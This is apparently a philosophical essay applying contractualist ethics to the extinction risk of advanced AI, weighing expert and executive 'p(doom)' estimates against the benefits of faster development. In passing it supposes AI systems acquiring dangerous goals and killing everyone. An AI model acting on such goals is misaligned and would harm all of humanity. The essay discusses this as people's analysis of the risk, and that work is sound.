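Three estimates favour Ben and two favour Ann. Raising the estimate from 0.1 to 5 percent multiplies Ann's complaint by fifty without changing the verdict, while raising it from 5 to 20 percent only quadruples her complaint but reverses the verdict. Disagreement between an expert who says 20 percent and one who says 90 therefore doesn't affect the verdict. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament spanned a 48-fold range, but if they had been estimating *p*, all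 but the top end of that range would favour Ben. The disagreement that matters is between people on opposite sides of 10 percent, and pooling their estimates could favour either Ann or Ben, depending on the pooling rule.

Ben's chance of a cure depends somewhat on *p*, because he can use a cure only if he is alive. If the extinction risk is 90 percent, his chance of gaining from fast development can hardly be 20 percent unless the cure arrives before the catastrophe. If we read the 20 percent as his chance given that humanity survives, the break-even probability falls from 10 to about 9.1 percent, and all five verdicts stay the same.

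### The benefits are in dispute too

Estimates of what AI will do for medicine also vary widely. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects huge medical advances within about 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* is more restrained. Its forecasts for rapid AI progress include a ten-year jump in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

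Bostrom hopes for far more than ten years from superintelligence, but he doubts that the systems just short of it would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. He also accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could come from specialised AI, or from research that doesn't use AI. If Ben's cure could come from a system too narrow to threaten anyone, he would lose very little from a delay to superintelligence, and *q* would be low.

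The break-even probability moves in proportion to *q*:

| *q* | Ben's complaint | Break-even | Estimates favouring Ben | Tie | Estimates favouring Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 years | 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5%, 20%, 90% |
| 10% | 2 years | 5% | 0.1%, 1% | 5% | 20%, 90% |
| 20% | 4 years | 10% | 0.1%, 1%, 5% | none | 20%, 90% |
| 40% | 8 years | 20% | 0.1%, 1%, 5% | 20% | 90% |

The 5 percent estimate is the only one for which the verdict fully reverses depending on how much good AI is likely to do. It was the median answer AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. A contractualist who adopted it would have to estimate AI's likely benefits before reaching a verdict.

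*p* and *q* probably rise and fall together, which is a further complication. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, observes that AI seems most dangerous in the futures where it could raise living standards the most. Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic, likewise writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that most people underestimate both how good and how bad the effects of powerful AI could be.

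Suppose a sceptic expects little from AI either way and puts *p* at 0.5 percent and *q* at 2 percent, while a believer in its power puts them at 15 and 40 percent. Both should side with Ben, whose complaint weighs 0.4 years against Ann's 0.2 on the sceptic's figures, and 8 against 6 on the believer's. But someone who combined the believer's *p* with the sceptic's *q* would side firmly with Ann, by 6 years to 0.4, and neither expert would agree. So there is a good case for taking our estimates of *p* and *q* from the same person.

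### Who has the strongest complaint

The break-even probability depends on whose complaints are compared. If Ben's complaint stays at 4 years, the break-even probability is 6.7 percent against a 20-year-old who would lose 60 years to extinction, and 50 percent against an old woman who would lose 8. If a dying child who would gain 70 years from a cure takes Ben's place, the complaint is 14 years at the same *q*, and the break-even probability against Ann rises to 35 percent.

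Most of these pairs become irrelevant when we compare only the strongest complaint on each side. Among people with ordinary lifespans, a healthy newborn has the most to lose from extinction, about 73 years by the global average life expectancy that Bostrom uses. The dying child has the strongest complaint against delay. Comparing those two gives a break-even probability of about 19 percent, nearly double the figure for Ann and Ben.

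Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are young and comfortable. This seems right as advice to each group, but the old don't necessarily have the strongest complaint against delay, because an ordinary cure would give an 85-year-old only a few more years. Their complaint would be the strongest if AI could make them young again, which is what Bostrom has in mind. An 85-year-old would then have as much to gain as a child, so the strongest complaint would belong to whoever was most likely to die waiting.

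He also points out that 170,000 people die every day. A contractualist who compares complaints one person at a time cannot use that total, because a million people in Ben's position have no stronger complaint than Ben alone. Scanlon's recent revision might let her count those people, but then she would also have to count everyone on Ann's side, which is most of the eight billion people alive.

The choice between the ex ante and ex post views made no difference to a complaint about extinction, because everyone shares the same fate, but it does affect complaints against delay. Suppose Ben's 20 percent chance of missing a cure is the product of an 80 percent chance that a delay would deprive the world of some cures and a one-in-four chance that his is among them. On the ex ante view, which considers his own prospects, his complaint is still 4 years. An ex post contractualist can instead consider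 whoever would miss a cure because of the delay. If each such person would lose 20 years, the complaint is 0.8 × 20 = 16 years, and the break-even probability against Ann is 40 percent. The 20 percent estimate of extinction risk is below that, so it now favours development, which makes the ex post view less cautious here than the ex ante view.

### How much risk Jones and Bostrom would accept

Jones and Bostrom have each calculated how much extinction risk would be worth taking for AI's benefits. Jones imagines a planner who maximises total well-being, and Bostrom estimates the life expectancy of people alive today, so neither calculation is contractualist.

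In Jones's simpler model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10 percent growth divided by 1 percent risk). For an average American today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. That figure rises as people get richer, so eventually it is time to stop. If extra consumption loses its value only slowly, that time comes after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Doubling the estimate of annual risk to 2 percent lowers the threshold from ten to five, which is already below six, so the best choice changes from 40 years of running AI to none.

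His second model has a single risk at the outset. The planner accepts it if it is below

1 − (well-being without AI ÷ well-being with successful AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The result depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit.

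In Bostrom's basic model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40. In a more modest variant in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, success adds 20 years to the 40.

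| Calculation | Result if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 10% growth a year | 35% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth a year | 4.9% |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 10% growth a year | 1.9% |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29% |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 26.5% |
| Bostrom | 60 years of life left instead of 40 | 33.3% |
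| Bostrom | 1,400 years of life left instead of 40 | 97.1% |

Wealth alone justifies only a small risk unless γ is close to 1. At a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. Longer life justifies much more risk because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units.

The 97 percent figure depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the next one. If people value each later year 3 percent less than the one before, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44 percent. The second is that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, but most of his paper is about waiting. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic timing model is 9.4 years. With the same pace of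 research but an initial risk of 5 percent, he finds it best to launch at once.

Waiting changes Ann's position as well as Ben's. If she would live to see a later, safer launch, a disastrous early launch would deprive her of 1,400 years instead of 40. Ben loses 1,400 years if he dies during the wait. Their losses are now about equal, so the break-even probability is roughly Ben's chance of dying before the later launch. We should compare that probability with how much waiting reduces the risk. On Bostrom's figures, an average person has about a 22 percent chance of dying during a ten-year delay, which is far below 97 percent and within the range where experts disagree.

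### What a contractualist can borrow

A contractualist can accept the way Bostrom weighs a person's gains against the same person's risks, because he does not add up gains and risks across people. On this weighing, the assumption that Ann has nothing to gain matters a great deal. If a successful launch were certain to give her 20 more years, she would have no complaint against a risk below 33.3 percent. A contractualist can also use Jones's limits. Although his planner counts people who are not yet born, the size of the population cancels out, and one person who cared only about herself and valued each future year 1 percent less than the one before would arrive at the same limits.

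A contractualist has to ask about the person who gets the worst bargain, and the average person may do much better. Jones points out that poor people would have reason to take larger gambles than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom assumes everybody who survives gets the new medicine, and sets aside the question of which countries would benefit most. Someone who would bear the danger but could never afford the treatment is in Ann's position, whatever happens to average life expectancy.

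Both also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones concedes that many people feel otherwise. An ex ante contractualist can accept this equivalence if nobody knows who the victims will be, but an ex post contractualist cannot, because some people are sure to die in the second case.

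It is also uncertain whether people in general have reason to want centuries of extra life. Bostrom considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about seventy, which would make a much longer delay best. He rejects it, partly because a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have, but rather weak evidence about the value of a ninth century of life.

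The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom ignores most of what people want, including the survival of future generations, and never mentions consent. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the analysis left out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that the calculation could inform it. For a contractualist, the lack of consent is not decisive, since Scanlon's test concerns what people could reasonably reject, whether or not anyone asks them. The comparison is flawed because surgery puts at risk only the patient, who also gets the benefit, while launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who aren't ill.

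A contractualist has to consider complaints against every alternative, including a third option of building AI while spending heavily on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the 10 million dollars at which American agencies commonly value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than the country's annual output per head. He finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. A taxpayer's complaint about losing 1 percent of her income is much lighter than Ann's or Ben's, so a principle that permits development without such spending is easier to reject than one that requires it. Whether the spending would answer Ann's complaint depends on the starting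 value of *p*. Jones's baseline assumption is that spending can remove at most half of the risk. That could bring an estimate of 15 percent below the 10 percent line, but it would leave an estimate of 90 percent far above it.

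## Objective chance as the measure of a complaint

So far, *p* has been whatever figure an expert gives. One way to make it independent of experts is to treat it as an objective chance, a probability that exists in the world regardless of what anyone knows. The weight of Ann's complaint would then depend on that chance, and an expert's estimate of it could be wrong. Steuwer defends this position, which he calls objective ex ante contractualism. On his view, every complaint belongs to a definite person who exists before the act, and we discount it by the objective chance that the act will harm that person.

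### A victim whom nobody can name

Most of Steuwer's cases come from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. In Dust, the case just before Wheel, the choice is again between saving Bob Johnson's leg and protecting forty million Californians from a danger. This time the danger is a cloud of dust that will kill exactly one of them, the only one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.

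Steuwer thinks we should not release the dust, because one Californian already has the gene and is certain to die if we do. We cannot name her, but "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" describes the same person however things turn out. Her complaint is the full loss of a life, and it outweighs Bob's complaint about his leg. As far as anyone can tell, each named Californian has a one in forty million chance of dying, the same as in Wheel, but that figure reflects only our ignorance. If we discounted complaints by it, Bob's would easily be the heaviest, which would favour releasing the dust.

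In Wheel, no description picks out the victim in advance. The wheel is indeterministic, so "the Californian whom the ball will hit" could turn out to be anybody. Each person therefore has only a trivial complaint, and Steuwer would let the wheel spin to save Bob's leg. This is hard to accept, and Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both cases. The reply is that Bob could fairly ask who objects to sparing him, and there would never be an answer if we sacrificed his leg, because the wheel would never spin.

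Steuwer has another argument against giving a complaint to whoever turns out to die. In the example, every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities add a chemical to the water. The chemical has an independent one in forty million chance of killing each person. Across the state, the chance that somebody dies is about 63 percent, so an ex post contractualist would probably forbid the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance is slightly over 1 percent, so the same contractualist may allow it. If California consisted of counties that size, each county could use the chemical but the state government could not, although every resident would face the same risk either way.

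Steuwer argues that the woman with the gene should count as much as a victim we can name. He imagines the president giving three speeches. In the first, the president apologises to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, in the second to the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that is, and in the third to whoever turns out to die. The first two apologies are to a particular person, but the third is to nobody in particular until the harm has happened. Frick would treat Charlotte differently from the unnamed woman because we can identify Charlotte. Steuwer answers that the contractualist test of whether we could justify an act to a person is already an idealisation. We have to consider complaints that nobody will ever raise, so it seems arbitrary to discount a complaint because we don't know whose it is.

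### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer calls the victim in Dust doomed because they had no chance of surviving, and the victim in Wheel luckless because they had an excellent chance. He borrows the philosopher John Broome's idea that people who miss out on a scarce good have a greater grievance if they could never have received it. Suppose strangers who don't know one another's birthdays give a prize to whichever of them has the earliest birthday in the year. The lottery looks fair to them, but only one of them could ever have won.

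His main example is a wartime story from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would fly with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have to fly. Those who flew would certainly die, but the overall survival rate would double. The base rejected the plan.

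Steuwer then changes the story so that nobody knows which planes have the bombs. Every pilot takes off, and those who find at the first target that their plane is empty fly on to safety. As far as anyone knows at takeoff, the plan lowers each pilot's risk of death from 75 to 50 percent. Steuwer finds the plan just as objectionable as before, and the objective view can explain this because half the pilots are already certain to die when they take off.

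One might object that a random draw decides who gets the loaded planes, so each pilot has a real 50 percent chance of getting one until the draw. Steuwer replies with Frick's Decomposition Test, which requires each act to be justifiable to everyone at the time. A fair draw doesn't justify the later order to take off. The test also rules out the random medical experiments that worried Scanlon.

The original story supports Steuwer better than the variation. A pilot who won't know which plane he has until the first target is twice as likely to come home under the new plan, and many pilots would surely choose it. People may also dislike the original plan because the commanders would be sending men to certain death, rather than leaving the killing to the enemy. Steuwer says his reaction would be the same if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders merely declined to call the planes back,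 but not everyone will share that reaction.

### Frick's reply

Frick thinks the distinction between objective and epistemic probability makes no moral difference. Rüger agrees, though he disagrees with Frick about most other things. Their disagreement with Steuwer is easiest to see with the third vaccine in Frick's example. It completely cures 999,000 of the million children but is certain to fail for the other thousand because of their genes.

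If we know who those children are, Frick would choose Vaccine 1, which paralyses a leg. But if we could identify them only with a very expensive test, he would allow the third vaccine. We could tell each child that the vaccine was "highly likely to benefit you", given reasonable limits on what we can spend to learn more about each case.

Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which would fail a different thousand children. We have tested all the children but lost the records in a computer failure, so we pick a vaccine at random. Before using it, we recover its records and learn the names of the thousand children it will fail. It would be unfair to switch now, since our only reason for favouring these children over the other thousand would be that we know their names.

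The table shows whether each view would allow a risky vaccine when the alternative is Vaccine 1, assuming that Vaccine 2's failures are a matter of objective chance.

| | Vaccine 2: luckless children | Vaccine 3: doomed, names unknown | Vaccine 3: doomed, names known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Steuwer | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ex post view | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

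The lost-records example is a good argument against Frick, but Steuwer can accept it, because both vaccines doom a thousand children whether or not we know who they are. He can also avoid the awkward result about the villain's hostages, because someone is already standing behind the ordinary glass and we should spare that person even if the boxes are opaque.

*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) gives Frick some support. The paradox is a conflict between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk. John argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases on any interpretation of probability, though it may not fit all of them at once.

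Explaining Dust may not require objective chance. Ossenkopp's account of linked outcomes uses only epistemic probabilities, and it seems to cover Wheel as well as Dust, since the ball that kills one Californian spares all the others. Anyone who agrees with Otsuka that the two cases deserve the same answer therefore has a reason to prefer Ossenkopp's account to Steuwer's.

### Whether there are any chances

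An objective view of complaints needs objective chances, and there may be none other than zero and one. Bradley (2017), in *Are objective chances compatible with determinism?*, sets out the usual argument. If a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, the laws of nature and the present state of the world must allow both heads and tails. But if the world is deterministic, they allow only one future, so every chance is either zero or one.

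This would be a serious problem for Steuwer's view. Wheel would become another version of Dust, since the eventual victim would be certain to die from the start. Everyone who is going to die on the roads next year would also be certain to die, and would have a full complaint against driving. The view would be about as restrictive as Scanlon's in 1998. Ann's complaint about extinction would weigh either nothing or the whole 40 years.

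Steuwer replies that whether the world is deterministic depends on the level at which we describe it. A complete description of every particle might settle how a coin will land, but a complete history of people and objects such as coins would settle neither that nor the next presidential election. In his example, a coin lands heads if flipped with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons, and tails if the force is very slightly greater. Nobody can choose to flip a coin that precisely. We can only choose to flip it, and that choice has a 50 percent chance of producing heads. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the outcome is no longer a matter of chance, although we should still be 50 percent confident of heads.

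He also notes that physicists use probabilistic laws to explain why ice melts in water. Those probabilities can't merely measure how little we know, because "our ignorance cannot explain" the melting.

Not all philosophers accept these higher-level chances. According to Bradley, Jonathan Schaffer dismisses them as "epistemic" and David Lewis called them "counterfeit". Aidan Lyon argues that they can't guide belief as real chances should, because anyone who knew the full history of the world and its laws would have no use for them. Bradley is more sympathetic and thinks the critics still have to show that there is a fundamental level where the real chances are found. In his thesis *One-by-One*, which contains an earlier version of his argument, Steuwer (2020) suggests that it may not matter whether these probabilities count as "chance", provided they are features of the world. That seems reasonable,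 though Rüger thinks a moral theory is much less attractive if it has to assume that objective probabilities exist at all.

It is harder to say what belongs to the level at which people act. People, coins and elections do, but it is unclear whether a gene does. If we include the gene because it is a physical fact about somebody's body, we should presumably also include the clot in a driver's artery that will cause a crash next week, and then many road victims are doomed after all. If we leave it out, the victim in Dust is merely luckless. Steuwer could say that a gene counts because it is a stable trait that a test would reveal. But then the strength of a complaint would depend partly on what people can find out, which is close to Frick's view.

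Timing causes a similar difficulty. Zameska points out that the danger in the revolver case is objective before somebody spins the cylinder and epistemic afterwards, because by then the round is either in line with the barrel or not. Similarly, before a company trains an AI system, there may be a real chance that it will acquire dangerous goals, but after training it either has them or it doesn't. On the objective view, the complaint against going ahead could therefore change greatly when training ends, even if nobody has learned anything. A contractualist testing a principle for the whole course of development should presumably use the chance at the outset.

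### Why frequencies don't help

We usually estimate chances from frequencies. As Bradley explains, the proportion of heads in a long run of tosses is evidence of a coin's chance of landing heads, and the chance explains the proportion. We have no such record for extinction by AI. We also can't take much comfort from humanity's survival so far, because people could never record their own extinction, however likely it had been.

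One could look at a wider class of events, but the result would depend on which class one chose, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. If advanced AI is one more new technology, none of a very large number of past cases has caused human extinction. If it is more like the arrival of a more intelligent species, the precedents are much worse, since many large animal species died out after humans reached their habitats. Car insurers face the same problem because each driver belongs to many groups with different accident rates, but they have enough data to compare narrow groups and see which differences matter, and nobody has such data for human extinction.

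Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining a chance as the frequency in a given class. Steuwer excludes this view from his account because, he says, such a probability is only a statistical fact about a group and has no obvious moral significance. Others hold that only long runs of similar events have chances. Human extinction can happen only once, so on that view it might lack an objective chance, and there would be nothing by which to discount Ann's complaint.

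A more promising view is that a chance belongs to a whole set-up. In Bradley's example, a biased coin would probably land heads less often on the Moon, because the bias has less effect in weaker gravity. Similarly, the chance that an AI system kills everyone depends on who builds it, what they use it for and how closely they watch it, so it isn't a property of the system alone. This view suits a contractualist, who wants to know the chance under a particular principle, but it doesn't help her find the number. Without a record of past cases, she would need a reliable theory, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. They may well be right, but the chance could still exist even if nobody knows how to measure it.

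### If alignment is either easy or hard

Suppose we are 90 percent confident that alignment is easy, in which case building advanced AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction. We are 10 percent confident that it is hard, in which case the chance is 90 percent. The average, weighted by our confidence, is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90% = 9.9%

Ann still stands to lose 40 years, and Ben's complaint stays at 4.

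| | Chance of extinction | Ann's complaint | Ben's complaint | Heavier complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 0.4 years | 4 years | Ben's |
| Alignment is hard | 90% | 36 years | 4 years | Ann's |
| Weighted average | 9.9% | 3.96 years | 4 years | Ben's, barely |

If we use the average, 9.9 percent, the two complaints are almost equal. But the true chance is either 1 or 90 percent, and in both cases one complaint is at least nine times as heavy as the other. A strict believer in objective chance would have to say that 9.9 percent is certainly wrong, and that nobody knows whether the true chance favours Ann or Ben.

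Steuwer's solution to Dust doesn't work here. In Dust, we know that somebody is doomed but not who, so we can find the real chance by describing the victim differently. With AI, we don't know whether anyone is doomed or nearly doomed. Everyone would die together, as in Gas, so Ann has the same chance of dying as everyone else however we describe her, and we don't know what that chance is.

His argument about informed consent fails for the same reason. In Dust, it seems to be in each Californian's interest, taken alone, to accept the dust in return for some modest benefit. But a guardian of all their interests would know that one of them would refuse if she had the facts, and could object on her behalf without knowing who she is. A guardian of everyone threatened by AI has no such knowledge. Even a fully informed Ann has only a slight complaint if alignment is easy, but she has an overwhelming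 one if it is hard, so the guardian can only ask how likely each case is.

So an objective ex ante contractualist seems to need credences about chances, a credence being a particular person's degree of belief. Philosophers normally connect the two through Lewis's Principal Principle, which Steuwer accepts. Under this principle, somebody who knows the chance of an event should have the same credence in it. Somebody who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their credence that it is the true one. That gives 9.9 percent, the same figure Frick would use.

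Steuwer could refuse this step. If it is arbitrary to let our ignorance of a victim's name affect her complaint, it may seem equally arbitrary to let our ignorance about alignment affect Ann's. On this stricter view, building AI would be wrong if alignment is in fact hard, though the builders might have an excuse.

But the stricter view conflicts with his own reasons for caring about risk. He says that risk is an issue for contractualists only if right and wrong depend on the evidence. If they depended on the facts, imposing a risk would be wrong only when it led to harm, and nobody could use that standard to make a decision. Nobody could use a standard that depends on an unknown chance either. Developers can't choose to build AI in a world where alignment is easy, any more than someone can choose the exact force of a coin toss.

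Steuwer has already taken the step in a less dramatic case. He imagines a vaccine that might cause harm either through a random mutation, which would make its victims luckless, or through a genetic predisposition, which would make them doomed. He says that we often don't know which mechanism is at work but often have information about which is more likely, and that it is right for this to affect what we do. A decision procedure is of little use if it requires a number that nobody knows, and he adds in *One-by-One* that his argument about levels also works if contractualism is a procedure for making decisions in risky cases.

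The stricter view also undervalues research. Suppose a harmless test would show for certain whether alignment is easy. If it is, development goes ahead after a short delay, and Ben loses 1 year, measured in the same way as his other complaint. If it isn't, development stops and he loses 4. On our credences, Ben's complaint against testing is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 years, and Ann's is only 0.36. Testing is much the best policy, since the strongest complaint against building at once is 3.96 years and the strongest against holding back is 4. But testing is never the single best choice on the true chances, because anyone who knew them would not need the test. If alignment is easy, building at once is better, and if it is hard, testing does no better than holding back.

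It is difficult to see why Ann should have a heavier complaint against the AI project in the easy-or-hard case than against one with a real 9.9 percent chance of killing everyone, though she may dread one more than the other. Her complaint might be heavier if doomed victims have stronger complaints than luckless ones, because in the easy-or-hard case she may have had hardly any hope from the start. But Broome's point was about fairness between people who receive a good and people who never could. The loaded planes were unfair to the pilots who got them, whereas if alignment is hard, nobody gets a better chance of survival than Ann.

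Objective chance is still useful where a hidden fact has already divided people into victims and survivors, as in Dust. There the objective view gives a different answer from Frick's, and arguably a better one. For extinction, the two views give the same answer, and it depends on somebody's credences. A second researcher could agree that the chance is either 1 or 90 percent but be only 80 percent confident that alignment is easy. The average would then be 18.8 percent, Ann's complaint would rise to about 7.5 years, and the verdict would favor her instead of Ben.

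## The estimates of those who impose the risk and those who bear it

If the weight of Ann's complaint depends on somebody's credence, the two obvious candidates are the AI developer, who imposes the risk, and Ann, who bears it.

### What the heads of AI companies have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Journalists responded by collecting well-known people's estimates, usually labelled "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that "doom" does not always mean extinction.

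Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports Amodei's best-known figure, a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that it goes "really, really well". He did not say that everybody would die in the bad futures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) nevertheless lists this figure just after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction.

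Elon Musk's estimate has ranged from 10 to 20 percent, according to Shontell (2026) in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that in July Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone but did not rule it out. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that when an interviewer asked him in September whether the chance of extinction was 10 percent, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

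| Person and company | Date | Figure | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | AI's future goes "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 | up to 20% | "Doom", undefined | Axios |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 2025 | None, but calls the underlying risk "pretty high" | "Doom", undefined | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | 2026 | None, but much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | "Doom", undefined | Scribner |
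| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2026 | None, but 10% would be unacceptable | AI kills everyone by 2030 | Reuters |

None of these statements gives a probability that AI will kill everyone. The clearest estimate came from an Anthropic employee, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers his estimate.

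Whose complaint is heavier can depend on how many of the bad futures end in everyone's death. Suppose Amodei's 25 percent is right and restraint would remove the whole danger. If everyone died in all the bad futures, Ann's complaint would weigh 10 years, more than Ben's 4. But if everyone died in fewer than 40 percent of them, *p* would be below 10 percent and Ben's complaint would be heavier.

Altman has set a limit without giving an estimate. Shontell (2026), in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, reports that he insists OpenAI has not taken, and would not take, a 10 percent risk of killing everyone. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how he knows this. He could answer that we can sometimes be confident a risk is small without being able to estimate it. That may be true of the models OpenAI has already released, but it is much less convincing for systems nobody has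 built yet.

### A taxi driver and a drawbridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares Altman with a taxi driver. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes, but you would of course refuse, because the jump carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

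Häggström notes three differences between this driver and Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5. We know the odds of a crash, but nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. The possible benefits and harms of AI are both vastly greater. And the driver, unlike Altman, asks for permission. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

A contractualist should hesitate over the second difference. Eight billion possible deaths don't make any one person's complaint heavier than four would, but a larger benefit does strengthen the complaint against holding back. A passenger with 40 years to live would give up about five months of expected life to save five minutes. The break-even probability of death is roughly one in four million, so the passengers hardly need to know the odds before refusing. Ben stands to gain 20 years from AI, which puts his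 break-even probability within the range where experts disagree. The comparison therefore works best for people who already believe the risk is high.

It does show what could go wrong if the risk-imposer's credence set the weight of a complaint. Suppose the driver used to do stunts and sincerely believes the chance of a crash is one in ten million. By his figure, each passenger would lose about two minutes in expectation and gain five, so he could justify the jump even though the passengers would be in just as much danger as before.

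Häggström also discusses Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest extinction probability a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Altman's 10 percent is also a limit of this kind. Under contractualism, though, a developer has no special authority to choose the limit, because the limit comes from comparing what Ann and Ben each stand to lose.

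### Holding developers to their own figure

There is still a good argument that developers must justify themselves at least by their own estimates. A developer who puts *p* at 20 percent can't honestly tell Ann that her complaint is trivial because someone else puts it at 0.1 percent. On the developer's own figure, Ann's complaint weighs 8 years and Ben's weighs 4, so the developer has a decisive reason to stop even if experts disagree about *p*.

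In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asks what it means for executives to warn of catastrophe while competing to make the technology more powerful. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and does not propose that Anthropic do so alone. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Altman has also said development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A contractualist can see the sense in asking the whole industry to slow down, since the principle under test covers every developer. But a developer who believes the risk is too high for everybody has no good argument for a principle that lets all developers continue.

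Using developers' own estimates would restrain only the developers who are worried. Suppose two companies do identical research, but the head of the first puts *p* at 0.1 percent and the head of the second puts it at 20 percent. Ann's complaint would weigh 0.04 years against the first company and 8 years against the second. The rule would stop the second company, which is probably more careful, and let the first continue.

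It would also give executives a reason to keep quiet. Many of them tone down their language in the press but express fear in private, Coxon says, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei says that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. Even if everyone were candid, a company might not have a single credence. Hubinger's and Amodei's figures are for different outcomes, and hundreds of their colleagues presumably have their own opinions.

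One could treat the developer's figure as a minimum, so that it could make Ann's complaint heavier but never lighter. The stunt driver could then no longer talk himself into jumping. But suppose the right figure for *p*, however we ought to determine it, is 1 percent, and one developer believes it is 20 percent. Work that is permissible for everyone else would be wrong for her. If she were the only person able to develop Ben's cure, he could fairly object that he was losing it because of her mistake.

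### What a developer's belief changes

The developer's belief fits better into the account of blame in Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Scanlon distinguishes whether an act is permissible from what it reveals about the person who does it. Permissibility depends on the reasons for and against the act, and the agent's motives don't usually affect it. Blame does depend on the agent's attitudes, because Scanlon thinks people are blameworthy when their conduct shows an attitude towards others that damages the relations others can have with them.

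Scanlon is mainly concerned with intentions, but the distinction also helps with beliefs. The right value of *p* in the table is the one the correct standard would give. The break-even probability is 10 percent.

| Right figure for *p* | Developer believes | Is going ahead permissible? | Is the developer to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 20% | Yes | Yes, for being willing to gamble with other people's lives |
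| 20% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 20% | 1% | No | Depends on how the developer came to believe it |

A historical case makes the second row easier to accept. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that they judged this very unlikely but went ahead without being able to rule it out. We now know that it was impossible. If one of them had thought ignition 20 percent likely and still gone ahead, the atmosphere would not have ignited, but we would judge that physicist much more harshly.

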